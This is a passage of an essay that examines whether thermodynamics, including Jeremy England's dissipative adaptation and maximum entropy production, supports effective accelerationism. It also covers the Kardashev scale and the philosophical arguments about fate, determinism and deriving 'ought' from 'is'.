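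They acknowledge that they chose the drive to produce this result. They then warn that the idea that driven systems drift towards whatever dissipates more heat is "too simple to be true in general". In a second model, they gave the particle two routes to the same well, and one route's barrier rises as the other's falls. The drive sometimes pushes the particle out along one route and then helps it return by the other. Average dissipation stays at zero while its fluctuations grow, and the particle becomes less likely to reach the well.

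Their other main example is closer to biology and economics. Two types of replicator start with one individual each and grow at rates of 1 and 2. After a running time of 10, the expected populations are about 22,000 and 485 million. Among outcomes with the same reversal probability, which here means roughly the same total population, the most likely is always the one in which the fast type dominates, and that outcome has also produced the most entropy. Perunov and his coauthors admit that the fast type's success is obvious without thermodynamics. They offer the model as a case where the thermodynamic reasoning gives an answer that is easy to check.

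The agreement depends on their assumption that both types are equally unlikely to undergo the reverse process. They set that rate at e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to affect which type wins. With that value, each copy of the slow type produces about 100.7 units of entropy and each copy of the fast type about 101.4, ignoring a small correction for population size. If the slow type's copying were harder to reverse, with a rate of e⁻¹¹⁰, it would produce about 110.7 units per copy, more than the fast type, and would still lose by the same margin. In this model, growth decides the competition, and dissipation rises with growth only if the replicators are equally hard to reverse.

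### What the result assumes, and what England does not claim

The derivation applies to a fixed collection of particles in a closed volume that exchanges heat with surroundings at one constant temperature. An outside force acts on the particles but not on the surroundings. To derive the four-term equation from the exact relation, Perunov and his coauthors also assume that the force follows a pattern that looks the same in reverse, and that it acts for long enough that the details of how the system started no longer affect it. A dish of particles on a shaking table may come close to meeting these conditions, but it is much less obvious that a planet does, let alone the universe.

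Even where its conditions hold, dissipative adaptation is a claim about a structure's past. If a drive reliably pushes matter into a new arrangement that it would not have reached otherwise and is unlikely to leave, the matter must have absorbed and dissipated an unusual amount of work on the way. This does not determine how much it will dissipate afterward. Perunov and colleagues give the example of a wine glass that shatters when someone sings at its resonant frequency. The glass breaks because it absorbs a lot of energy from the sound, and the shards then absorb much less. The researchers expect other systems, such as those that replicate, to get better at dissipating energy over time. In either case, the final arrangement bears traces of its history.

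Jezos and bayeslord describe only the direction in which matter gets better at capturing free energy. They could reply that economies belong with the replicators, since a factory can help build another factory. That is a reasonable argument, but it is about economies, and the theorem applies equally to the singing and the shattering.

In the published paper, Perunov and his coauthors also distinguish their result from "maximum entropy production" principles, which hold that systems out of equilibrium settle into whatever state produces entropy fastest. Such a principle would support effective accelerationism much better than their result does. They say their result differs because it concerns the history of a structure instead of its current rate of dissipation, and because it includes the penalty for fluctuations.

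Perunov and colleagues grew more cautious between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint's abstract, they argued for "a general tendency in driven many-particle systems" to organise themselves into states formed through reliable absorption and dissipation of work. In the Physical Review X abstract, they offer only to discuss the "possible relevance" of the principle to self-organisation. They also added the wine glass to the published version. It isn't clear whether referees asked for these changes or they had second thoughts, but anyone who relies on the preprint's wording is relying on a bolder claim than the published one.

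### Bacteria and self-copying molecules

England's best-known numbers come from his 2013 paper, which is about replication and sets a minimum on the entropy it must produce. Suppose a replicator makes copies at a rate g, and each new copy turns back into its original ingredients at a rate δ. England's extension of Crooks's relation then gives

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)

With 10 units of entropy per copy, for example, the growth rate g can be at most about 22,000 times the decay rate δ. All else being equal, a replicator that dissipates more can grow faster, and accelerationists probably find this the most encouraging part of England's work. But the limit applies to the ratio of the two rates, so a replicator that falls apart ten times as readily can copy itself ten times as fast for the same amount of heat. England himself observes that one way to succeed is to be simpler in construction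 and quicker to wear out.

England applied the idea to an RNA molecule that Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce had bred in the laboratory to copy itself. It doubles in about an hour, and RNA of this kind has a half-life of about four years in water. From these figures he calculated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. It releases about 10. DNA's half-life is far longer, around 30 million years, so its minimum would be 16 kilocalories. That is more than the reaction releases, so DNA could not copy itself this way at the same speed. England suggested this might be why RNA came before DNA in the history of life.

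For the gut bacterium *E. coli*, England needed the chance that a new cell would turn back into the food it came from. Nobody will ever observe this, so he estimated the chance that all the cell's peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, would break on their own within a single 20-minute division. That must be more likely, so it sets an upper limit. A cell contains about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts around 600 years in water, which gave him a minimum of about 42 units of heat per bond. Measurements show that a fast-growing cell releases about 220, a little over five times as much.

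The estimate depends on how the imaginary cell falls apart. In a preprint the year before, England (2012) had modelled the disintegration differently and found a minimum of about 75 units per bond, which put the bacterium within a factor of three of the limit. The comparison is also a weak test of the theory. Every real bacterium has to release more heat than a correct minimum, so the comparison could have exposed a mistake but could not show that dissipation drives growth. If anything, the gap is evidence against that idea. According to MIT News, the finding suggests that bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law, and England thought they were unlikely to evolve to that limit because they have many other things to do besides dividing.

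Physicists have disagreed about how much England's 2013 result means. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (Ruelle 2015) rederives his relation using deterministic instead of random dynamics, and judges that it rests on "serious physical ideas". *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky 2024) accepts the general framework but argues that England misapplied it to replicators.

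Kolchinsky objects to δ, which in England's formula has to be the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients that made it. The true reverse of copying needs two copies, one to act as the catalyst while the other comes apart. Its rate therefore grows with the square of the population, whereas England's model of population growth requires a fixed rate per individual. Assuming that each copy falls apart into its ingredients by itself doesn't solve the problem. If copies disappeared mainly that way, thermodynamics would require the ingredients to assemble mainly without help from existing copies, and the thing would not be a replicator.

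Real replicators usually decay into something other than their raw materials. Dead bacteria, for example, do not turn back into glucose and oxygen. England had dealt with this by assuming that reversal is always slower than ordinary decay, but Kolchinsky found an exception in England's own RNA example. With enough pyrophosphate in the solution, reversal can take about a minute per link, while ordinary breakdown in water takes about four years. The assumption may well be true for *E. coli*, but then the limit is almost meaningless. About 5 in 10,000 cells die per generation, and putting that rate into the formula gives a minimum entropy production of 7.6 units for a whole cell. Splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, produces more than that. England estimated that the cell actually produces 3.3 × 10¹¹ units, more than 40 billion times the minimum.

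This seems right, and it undermines any attempt to infer growth rates from dissipation. It doesn't affect Crooks's relation or the replicator model in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, in which Perunov and his coauthors had already made the reverse process depend on pairs of replicators. Kolchinsky (2025) has examined thermodynamics and natural selection among molecules that copy themselves in a reactor, a much smaller setting than an economy and one where researchers can compare the theory with chemical measurements.

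### Simulated chemicals and small robots

Two simulations published in 2017 tested dissipative adaptation more directly. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated a toy chemistry in which particles move at random and react with one another while a periodic force pushes on them. The particles formed structures that resonated at the frequency of the force, as a child on a swing goes higher when someone pushes in time. These structures absorbed more work than others, and the extra work helped stabilise them. Nothing in the simulation had to copy itself, so natural selection in the usual sense was not responsible.

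Jordan Horowitz and England simulated a network of 25 chemical species with randomly chosen reactions. They made strong driving available only at rare combinations of concentrations, so a mixture had to be finely tuned to get much energy from its environment. Over long times, the networks were biased towards these finely tuned states. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (Ueltzhöffer, 2020) cites both simulations as support for the theory. They show that the effect can occur, but they are computer models that the theory's own developers designed, and they cannot show how often ordinary matter behaves this way.

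The results were also mixed. Marsh, who calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial", quotes Kachman, Owen and England on a case in their toy chemistry where absorbing a lot of work led to an irreversible change, but the resulting structures were "less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors". This matches the wine glass example, although the same simulation produced resonance in other cases.

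Perunov and colleagues point to an experiment that offers some suggestive evidence. Silver nanorods assembled under light of different colours, and the assemblies came to resonate with whichever colour was shining on them. This is what the theory would lead one to expect, though the experimenters had not set out to test it.

In 2021 Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues reported an experiment with small robots called smarticles. Each has a body and two flapping arms and can't get anywhere by itself, but when the researchers put three of them inside a ring, they pushed one another about. The team was testing a theory about rattling, their term for how random the robots' movements are in a given arrangement. The theory predicts that the probability of an arrangement falls exponentially as its rattling rises. Sand on a vibrating plate similarly collects along the lines where the plate shakes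 least.

As predicted, the three robots kept falling into orderly, repeating dances with low rattling. Which dance appeared depended on the flapping pattern the researchers had programmed into the arms. This is the best laboratory evidence that England's line of research has produced, and it supports the idea that a driven system can become matched to whatever drives it. But rattling measures randomness, not energy use. Robots that settle into a predictable dance have not become better at capturing free energy, and the researchers did not say they had.

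### From dissipation to intelligence

Jezos and bayeslord need the physics to favour intelligence in particular, but the theory gives little support for this. Ueltzhöffer, who is sympathetic to dissipative adaptation, notes that it does not explain what sets living, intelligent systems apart from other stable structures that dissipate energy, such as flames, lightning strikes, stars and Jupiter's Great Red Spot. The Sun, a fairly simple object, dissipates far more energy than all life on Earth.

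He proposes a way to close the gap, and it begins with a result from 2012 by Susanne Still and colleagues. A system that responds to a changing environment stores some information about it. Part of that information helps to predict what the environment will do next and the rest does not. Still and her colleagues proved that the useless part sets a minimum on the work the system wastes:

information stored − information that predicts ≤ work dissipated, in units of kT

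A very efficient system therefore can't store much information that has no predictive value. Ueltzhöffer combines this with a picture of structures that feed on other structures. Sunlight sustains plants, for example, which sustain other organisms. Each layer has less free energy available than the one below it, but the energy needed to maintain a complicated structure doesn't fall by as much. The upper layers can survive only if they use energy efficiently, which requires them to predict.

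This idea is attractive, but it implies that scarcity favours intelligence. The pressure to predict is strongest when a structure can barely extract enough work to maintain itself, because a structure with energy to spare can waste some and still persist. Ueltzhöffer also presents the idea as a hypothesis. He suggests simulating a source of free energy that is hard to reach, varies over time, and provides only slightly more work than a structure needs to keep going, then looking for predictive behaviour in the structures that form.

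## Whether nature favours civilisations that use more energy

The idea that nature rewards energy use is older than effective accelerationism. In 1922 the American mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more of the available energy, as long as some of it remains unused. Ecologists now call this the maximum power principle. Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton extended it in 1955 to "many kinds of systems, both living and non-living". *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) cites both works and goes further, arguing that thermodynamics pushes civilisations to use ever more energy. The effective accelerationists' argument depends on this claim.

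Lotka's principle fits a good deal of biology. Trees spend years building trunks whose main use is to lift their leaves above other trees' leaves. Yeast often ferments sugar even when there is enough oxygen to burn it completely, which wastes most of the energy but uses up the sugar before slower microbes can get it. The principle fits other cases badly. Some microbes buried beneath the seabed live on so little energy that they may go centuries without dividing, and a microbe that needed more would starve there. Lotka's condition about spare energy covers such cases, but it also means the principle predicts an advantage from high energy use only in some environments.

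Civilisations do have plenty of spare energy around them. But countries don't reproduce as organisms do, and people in countries that use a lot of energy per head generally have fewer children than people in countries that use little. Conquest is a more plausible mechanism, since nineteenth-century states with coal-powered ships and factories overran many that had neither. This supports a social version of Lotka's idea, but it depends on states attacking one another. Where they don't, a country can use several times as much energy per person as another with no sign of displacing it, as Qatar does compared with Switzerland.

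### Maximum entropy production

The other older proposal is the maximum entropy production hypothesis, that driven systems settle into whatever state produces entropy fastest.

Its best-known success came in 1975, when the climate scientist Garth Paltridge divided the Earth into boxes between the equator and the poles. He assumed that winds and currents carry whatever amount of heat between the boxes produces the most entropy, rather than calculating the winds and currents themselves. The temperatures he got were close to the measured ones.

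A made-up planet with two regions shows how this works. Suppose that without any wind the tropics would sit at 300 kelvin and the poles at 240, and that each unit of heat the wind moves cools the tropics by half a degree and warms the poles by half a degree. If the wind moves F units, it produces entropy at the rate

F × (1/T_poles − 1/T_tropics)

With no wind, F is zero and so is entropy production. If the wind moves 60 units, both regions reach 270 kelvin, so the bracket is zero and entropy production is again zero. Entropy production is highest in between, at about 30 units, when the tropics are at 285 kelvin and the poles at 255. Paltridge's assumption is enough to calculate that state without describing the wind.

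The omission is also the main weakness. *Predictive use of the Maximum Entropy Production principle* (2013) points out that Paltridge's model leaves out the planet's rotation, although climate scientists believe it largely shapes how temperature varies with latitude. In simulations described in *Planetary Atmospheres as Non-Equilibrium Condensed Matter* (2011), an Earth that spins five times as fast develops several jet streams in each hemisphere, while one that takes 100 days to rotate has winds that circle it faster than its surface turns. According to *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021), the hypothesis matches horizontal patterns of temperature and cloud but fails for vertical heat transport, which produces most of the entropy in Earth's atmosphere.

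Roderick Dewar tried to prove the hypothesis in 2003 and 2005 using information theory. But *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (2007) found that, close to equilibrium, his first derivation leads to minimum entropy production, not maximum. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) identified a "fundamental problem" in the analysis on which both of Dewar's papers rely. The hypothesis may still be a useful shortcut for some climate problems, but it is a poor basis for forecasts about societies, where nobody has had even the kind of success Paltridge had.

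### Chains of silver

Han and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in a system simple enough to measure. They distinguish their "law", which concerns the path a system takes, from the hypothesis about where it ends up. They suspended silver flakes in alcohol between two electrodes and applied a high voltage through a resistor, which limited the current. The flakes eventually lined up into a chain that conducted electricity. In 21 runs, the final current averaged 96.6% of the most the circuit could carry, so the circuit as a whole was producing heat, and therefore entropy, at close to the maximum rate.

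They then connected two identical vials side by side. In 14 of 15 runs, only one vial kept a chain. Once the first chain formed, the voltage across both vials collapsed to a level too low to form a second. Both vials kept a chain only at 300 volts, the highest setting.

This is a neat demonstration of how one structure can starve its rivals. It is weaker evidence for a law of nature, because the circuit's design guarantees most of the result. With a fixed voltage V, the total heat produced per second is

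V² / (R_resistor + R_chain)

so anything that lowers the chain's resistance R_chain raises the total. A piece of copper wire would reach the maximum too. If the power supply held the current I fixed instead, the heat would be I² × (R_resistor + R_chain), and a chain that formed would reduce it. Whether self-organisation raises or lowers entropy production therefore depends on what is driving the system, and it isn't obvious which kind of power supply a civilisation resembles.

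The same circuit also shows that the two older proposals, which people often treat as one, predict different outcomes. At 80 volts with a 500-kilohm resistor, the chain receives the most power, 3.2 milliwatts, when its resistance equals the resistor's. The whole circuit then produces 6.4 milliwatts of heat, half its maximum of 12.8 milliwatts, which it approaches only as the chain's share falls towards zero. The silver chain's resistance fell below the resistor's, which moved the circuit closer to its maximum heat output but reduced the power the chain received, so the silver did not maximise power if "power" means what the structure itself receives.

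Han and colleagues see a parallel with people, who now release far more energy in power stations and data centres than in their own bodies. They made the two vials as alike as they could, and a small random head start decided which one took the current, which weakens their claim that the most efficient path wins. In one run the winning chain broke after about 140 seconds and the other vial took over.

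### A tree, a planet and the universe

A critic on LessWrong applied the physics that effective accelerationists cite to larger and larger systems, starting with a single tree. The critic imagined a barrier around the tree and its soil that lets only light and heat through. The tree absorbs sunlight, stores some of the energy as sugar, burns the sugar and eventually releases all the energy as heat. Without the tree, the same sunlight would fall on dark soil and turn into heat at once. Both cases dissipate about the same amount of energy, so dissipation gives no reason to expect a tree rather than bare soil.

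One reader objected that a tree does dissipate energy better than no tree, and the critic conceded that this depends on details such as the colour of the soil. A forest is much darker than desert sand and so absorbs more light. The critic's argument about seeds looks shakier. The critic thought a rotted seed could come back to life more easily than a grown tree could shrink back into a seed, and concluded that the equation seemed to favour the dead seed. But as the reader pointed out, a good seed in good soil is overwhelmingly likely to grow. Nobody can calculate how likely either reversal is, so intuitions about them prove little.

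The argument is stronger for the planet as a whole. People use roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of energy. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 6,000 times as much, and nearly all of it becomes heat whether it falls on a city or a lava field. A solar panel mostly diverts sunlight that would have warmed the roof, and the electricity it produces also becomes heat after powering a laptop. Burning coal does add heat now, but the energy came from sunlight that plants captured hundreds of millions of years ago. Nuclear power is a clearer exception, since most of the uranium in a reactor would otherwise have kept its energy for billions of years.

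Civilisation would be a roundabout way to produce more entropy, even if nature favoured doing so, because the Earth could produce more by absorbing slightly more sunlight. The planet reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. Lowering that share by one percentage point, by melting ice or thinning the clouds, would make the Earth absorb around 1,700 terawatts more, which is over 80 times all human energy use.

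England's theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it. The universe can only run down, regardless of which futures Jezos and bayeslord think it favours.

### Where the universe keeps its entropy

Even if the universe did favour high entropy, life would be an odd way to produce it. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, added up the entropy of everything in the observable universe. The main entries, in units of Boltzmann's constant, are:

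| Component | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes left by dead stars | 6 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Light, mostly left over from the Big Bang | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Neutrinos left over from the Big Bang | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Gas within and between galaxies | 7 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 1 × 10⁸¹ |

The first figure could be off by a factor of about two either way, which hardly matters when the two figures differ by a factor of millions. The cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events happening now can never affect us, has far more entropy still, about 2.6 × 10¹²². In *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024) revised the horizon's figure to 3.0 × 10¹²² and still expected supermassive black holes to hold more entropy than anything else now known inside it. Living things contribute too little to be listed separately.

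Black holes dominate because their entropy grows with the square of their mass M:

S = 4πkGM² / (cħ)

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Doubling a black hole's mass quadruples its entropy, so a given lump of matter adds more entropy when it falls into a bigger hole. The LessWrong critic compared this with breeding bacteria, and found that feeding the nutrients to a black hole would always produce more entropy. The comparison is just as lopsided for the Earth. Handling sunlight for 4.5 billion years has produced roughly 4 × 10⁵⁴ units of entropy here. Dropping the planet into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would produce about 3 × 10⁷⁸.

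A much bigger civilisation would not close the gap. The critic imagined one that uses the entire energy output of the Milky Way and saves an inhabited solar system by nudging a small black hole off course, so that it never merges with another. If each hole has three times the Sun's mass, the merger would have produced almost 2 × 10⁷⁸ units of entropy, so by that standard the civilisation should have let the solar system be destroyed. If it used 10³⁷ watts and released its waste heat at the temperature of deep space, it would need around 200 billion years to make up for the lost entropy, more than ten times the present age of the universe.

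### Life as a local shortcut

Defenders of the thermodynamic argument can reply that a system can only move to states it can reach, and an enormous barrier keeps the Earth from becoming a black hole. On a planet's surface, living things may be the best dissipators available, and the critic accepts that this is possible.

The reply works best where energy would otherwise stay stored. A pan of liquid heated gently from below carries heat upwards by conduction, but past a threshold it forms rolling cells that carry the heat faster. *The Thermodynamics of Life as a Speculative Model for Planetary Technology* uses these cells to introduce a family of theories in which order arises because it helps energy disperse. Microbes at hot springs on the seabed similarly combine hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane, a reaction that releases energy but barely proceeds without them. Power stations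 also release energy stored in coal and uranium, and this is probably the best physical case for thinking that matter driven by a flow of energy sometimes produces things like civilisations.

But the claim now covers only particular stores of energy in particular places, and finding out whether life will unlock each one requires studying its chemistry. It no longer covers sunlight, most of which becomes heat with or without life. It also gives no reason to expect endless growth, because a structure that feeds on a store of energy uses it up. According to the same survey, whirlwinds and similar structures exhaust the gradients that sustain them, whereas living things persist. If persistence is what sets life apart, how fast a form of life burns energy may be a poor guide to whether it lasts.

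### Direction without speed

The second law of thermodynamics sets the direction of change but not its speed. Burning coal would have raised total entropy at any time since the seams formed about 300 million years ago, yet most of the coal remained unburned. Chemists use thermodynamics to work out which way a reaction can go, and kinetics to work out how fast. The speed depends largely on the energy barrier between the reactants and the products, and such a barrier also keeps diamond from turning into graphite.

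In the silver experiments, the speed at which chains formed depended strongly on the voltage. Using silver nanowires instead of flakes, Han and colleagues found that the time before a chain formed was roughly proportional to V^−6.75, where V is the voltage, so halving the voltage made the wait about 100 times as long. With flakes, they saw no chain below about 40 volts, and the silver eventually sank. The alcohol and the silver were the same, and the second law applied throughout. Han and colleagues conclude that maximisation may hold only when the driving force is strong enough to overcome gravity and random jostling.

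Prices, building permits and laws are barriers too, and people can raise or lower them. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 with plenty of coal still in the ground. That coal holds as much energy as before, but physics doesn't determine when it will be released. Accelerationists could answer that somebody will burn it eventually, but they would have to base that prediction on how people behave.

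Someone can believe that entropy production has a strong tendency to speed up and still treat its pace as a matter of policy. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* (2025) builds on Lotka and accepts that evolution increases the rate at which life and its surroundings produce entropy. It proposes that societies limit this acceleration by choosing the options that produce the least entropy, at least for entropy that the Earth cannot export to space.

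### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted possible alien civilisations by how much energy they control, to help astronomers think about what signals to look for. In the version people use today, a Type I civilisation commands the energy available to its planet, a Type II civilisation the full output of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. Kardashev's own Type I was much more modest, close to what humanity already used in 1964. The astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula:

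K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. At 20 terawatts humanity scores about 0.73. Each further tenth of a point takes ten times as much energy.

Verdon treats the scale as a measure of progress. He told Hsu in 2026 that people will have to climb it and that this "is our destiny", although he also said that some people could refuse and others would leave them behind. But the scale measures only how much energy people use, whatever they get from it. If a city replaces its old light bulbs with LEDs, it gets the same light from a fraction of the power and moves down the scale. In the same interview Verdon marvelled that very clever people run on 20 watts, orders of magnitude less than Anthropic's AI model Mythos, but the scale would rank the brain lower for using less power.

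Han and colleagues make the boldest forecast. They call the climb "not optional or cultural" and say that humanity, if it survives the present period, will inevitably reach Type I within 200 to 500 years and Type II between 3,000 and 10,000 years later. These dates don't match their own graph, which extends the past two centuries of energy use at a steady growth rate of 1.5% a year and reaches Type I around the year 2600 and Type II around 4100. The graph's date for Type I is later than the range in the text, and its 1,500-year gap between the two types is half the shortest gap the text gives. They also describe the dates as probable but not definite, which is hard to reconcile with "inevitably".

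The curve is an extrapolation that doesn't use the law of maximum entropy production. The researchers explain that such a law risks being circular, because any rate a system reaches can be called the maximum that the constraints allowed. They avoided this in the laboratory by working out the circuit's maximum beforehand, but nobody can do that for a civilisation. They also speculate that civilisations beyond Type II would turn to extremely efficient computers that give off little detectable waste heat. If the law fits both civilisations that give off a lot of detectable heat and those that give off almost none, astronomers will struggle to test it.

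Heat would limit growth in energy use on Earth long before the year 2600. The power a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If people released an extra 120,000 terawatts on Earth, for example from nuclear fusion, the temperature at which the planet radiates would have to rise by about 19%, or nearly 50 °C. Han and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest moving the most energy-intensive work into space. They cite a SpaceX proposal for up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Even if each captured a megawatt, the fleet would supply one terawatt, a twentieth of what people use now.

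Energy use per person has fallen in some rich countries even as their economies grew. The average American used about a fifth less energy in 2023 than in 1979, although output per person had roughly doubled. Britain as a whole used about a quarter less in 2023 than in 2000, with more people and a larger economy. Part of the fall occurred because both countries now import goods they once made, so the energy used to make them is counted elsewhere. World energy use is still rising, and the average person in China now uses more than the average Briton. Greater efficiency can also increase total energy use by making energy services so cheap that people use far more of them. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* describes this outcome as highly likely. American electricity demand, nearly flat for more than a decade after 2007, is growing again, partly because of AI data centres.

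Energy use may well keep rising for a long time. But rich societies have shown they can grow richer for decades while using less energy per person. A thermodynamic drive towards maximum energy use gives no reason to expect this. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s. If they all used energy at today's American rate, they would use roughly 100 terawatts, less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Humanity would score 0.8 on the Kardashev scale.

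## Whether a physical tendency can settle what people should do

Even if the accelerationists were right that thermodynamics pushes every civilisation towards using more energy and building cleverer machines, it would not follow that people's choices make no difference, or that people ought to help the process along. Philosophers worked out why long before computers existed.

### The idle argument

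Ancient philosophers knew an argument that a settled future makes effort pointless. Cicero's *De Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC) illustrates it with the example of illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to, a doctor can't change that. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is useless. The Greeks called this the idle argument, because anyone who believed it would spend their whole life doing nothing.

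Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate and still rejected the argument. He thought some fated events are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, perhaps he will die then whatever he does. Other events are fated together with further events. Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, and Milo can't compete at Olympia without an opponent. In the same way, if you are fated to recover, you may also be fated to call the doctor who cures you.

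Hugh Rice, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, thinks this reply is right, because a patient may recover as a result of seeing the doctor. He adds that fatalism might still be a problem for people trying to decide what to do, though the idle argument doesn't show that it is.

Chrysippus's distinction helps sort forecasts. The Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years, as far as anyone knows, whatever people do. Advanced AI, however, requires chip factories, power stations and thousands of people who agree to do the work, so if its arrival is fated, all of that is fated too. The claim that "AI will arrive whatever anyone does" is therefore false if taken literally. In *Fatalism*, Craig (1998) describes the view that human choices have no influence on future events as "barely coherent".

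People who call AI inevitable usually mean only that it will arrive because enough people will choose to build it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the same point about Karl Marx's socialist revolution. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes him as saying that if the revolution is inevitable, it is "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do".

This kind of inevitability makes sense, but it is a prediction about choices, and the rational choice depends on what people know. If the leaders of every AI company became convinced that their next model would probably kill them, the rational choice would change, and the prediction would have to change too. Cohen's own example also gives reason to doubt such predictions, because the revolution still hasn't come to the rich industrial countries where Marx mainly expected it.

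### Whether choice survives determinism

Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the past together fix everything that happens. It is a much stronger claim than any about thermodynamic tendencies, so it is a good test of whether physics could leave people with nothing to decide.

According to Cicero, the Greek philosopher Carneades argued that if earlier causes produce every event in one connected chain, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. He concluded that not everything happens by fate, because some things plainly are in our power.

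Aulus Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae*, reports that Chrysippus defined fate as an unalterable chain of circumstances but still held that people control their own plans. Chrysippus used a cylinder to explain how. A push starts the cylinder moving, but it rolls because it is round, and the same push would only make a box slide. Similarly, events outside us prompt our decisions, but what we decide depends on what we are like.

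Philosophers now call this position compatibilism, and Maden (2024) reports in *Compatibilism* that most of them accept it. Thomas Hobbes gave a simple version in the seventeenth century, in which a man is free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he wants. Determinism doesn't mean that something is always stopping him, so he can be free even if physics fixed his wants long ago.

Critics objected that a free person must also have been able to do something else. Compatibilists such as A. J. Ayer replied that she had this ability as long as she would have done something else if she had wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) uses the example of a girl called Danielle to explain why this reply failed. Danielle has a condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a choice between a blond puppy and a black one, and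 she picks the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she couldn't want to, so she wasn't able to choose it. Many later compatibilists stopped requiring the ability to do otherwise and looked instead at how a person reaches a decision, for example whether she would respond to a good reason against it.

People can make technology policy without settling this dispute. Like the thermodynamic picture of society, determinism applies equally to people who ban a technology and people who build it, so it is not a reason to side with either. A perfect physicist might be able to predict how a parliament will vote on an AI bill, but the members don't have that prediction. Even if they did, they would still need to know whether the bill was a good idea.

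### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that every moral system he had read moved suddenly from what is the case to what ought to be the case, without explaining how one followed from the other. Hume thought that a conclusion about what people ought to do needs at least one premise about what ought to be the case.

In the last step of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord move from a physical tendency to what people should do. That step needs a premise such as "people should help along whatever the universe makes likely", which hardly anyone believes as a general rule. One reader replied by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body feed younger organisms.

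The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley made the classic case against taking moral instruction from nature in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. Huxley, Charles Darwin's best-known defender, agreed that moral feelings had evolved but said immoral feelings had too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he wrote in *Evolution and Ethics*.

T. H. Huxley thought people were confusing "fittest" with "best". The fittest organisms are those that suit the conditions, and if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red. He concluded that a society makes ethical progress by fighting the "cosmic process", the natural struggle that kills off the weak, instead of copying it. In his view, society should try to make as many people as possible fit to survive.

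Huxley's critics thought he had set ethics too sharply against nature. The Spectator answered within days that evolution had produced moral obligations as much as it had shaped a falcon's beak. The American philosopher John Dewey, in his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), pointed to places in the lecture where Huxley softened the contrast. The critics were probably right, since animals that cooperate often survive because of it. But this doesn't help an accelerationist, because if evolution produced both ambition and restraint, showing that ambition is natural gives no reason to prefer it.

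An accelerationist could give a better reply by openly stating a value instead of appealing to the will of the universe. Someone who thinks it would be good for the universe to contain more intelligent life can use physics and economics to work out how to bring that about, just as a doctor can go from "this pill lowers blood pressure" to "you should take it" if the patient wants lower blood pressure. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* occasionally argues this way, as when it says that clinging to the human form is counterproductive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Hume would not object to this kind of argument, but it gives readers who don't share the goal no reason to follow the advice.

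Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" asks even less of the reader. Whatever you care about, somebody has to be around to look after it, and a society that falls too far behind its rivals may not be.​​​​

That argument is worth taking seriously, because a peaceful country can't protect anyone once an aggressive neighbour has conquered it. But it matters who or what survives. Someone who loves oak trees would take little comfort from Huxley's thriving lichens, and someone who values human life has the same reason to worry about a world of successful machines that don't value it. People who accept the argument's premise can also disagree about which policy makes survival more likely. Someone who thinks rushing to build AI is the greatest danger to survival can argue from the same premise for slowing down.

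### Urging people towards the inevitable

People who call progress unstoppable also work hard to promote it. Critics say this makes their position self-defeating, because something that will happen anyway, like the sunrise, doesn't need promoting.

Marxists have faced the same charge for well over a century. Molyneux observes that Marx combined a revolutionary will to change the world with a scientific analysis of the laws of history. Marx answered in the preface to *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

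Accelerationists can similarly hold that advanced AI is certain to arrive, that its date is still open, and that an earlier date is better because more people will live to benefit. These claims are consistent, and they fit Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument, since the accelerationists' campaign may be one of the causes of AI's arrival.

But like Mechanize's appeal to engineers, this gives up the claim that the date is fixed. Speeding AI up may be easier than slowing it down, because one well-funded company can speed it up alone, while a long delay requires many companies to hold back. If the leading company is six months ahead and gives up, the second company will get there about six months later than the leader would have, though it could take longer if it had been copying the leader. This is a good reason to think that delay is difficult, but it doesn't show that delay is impossible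 or would be bad.

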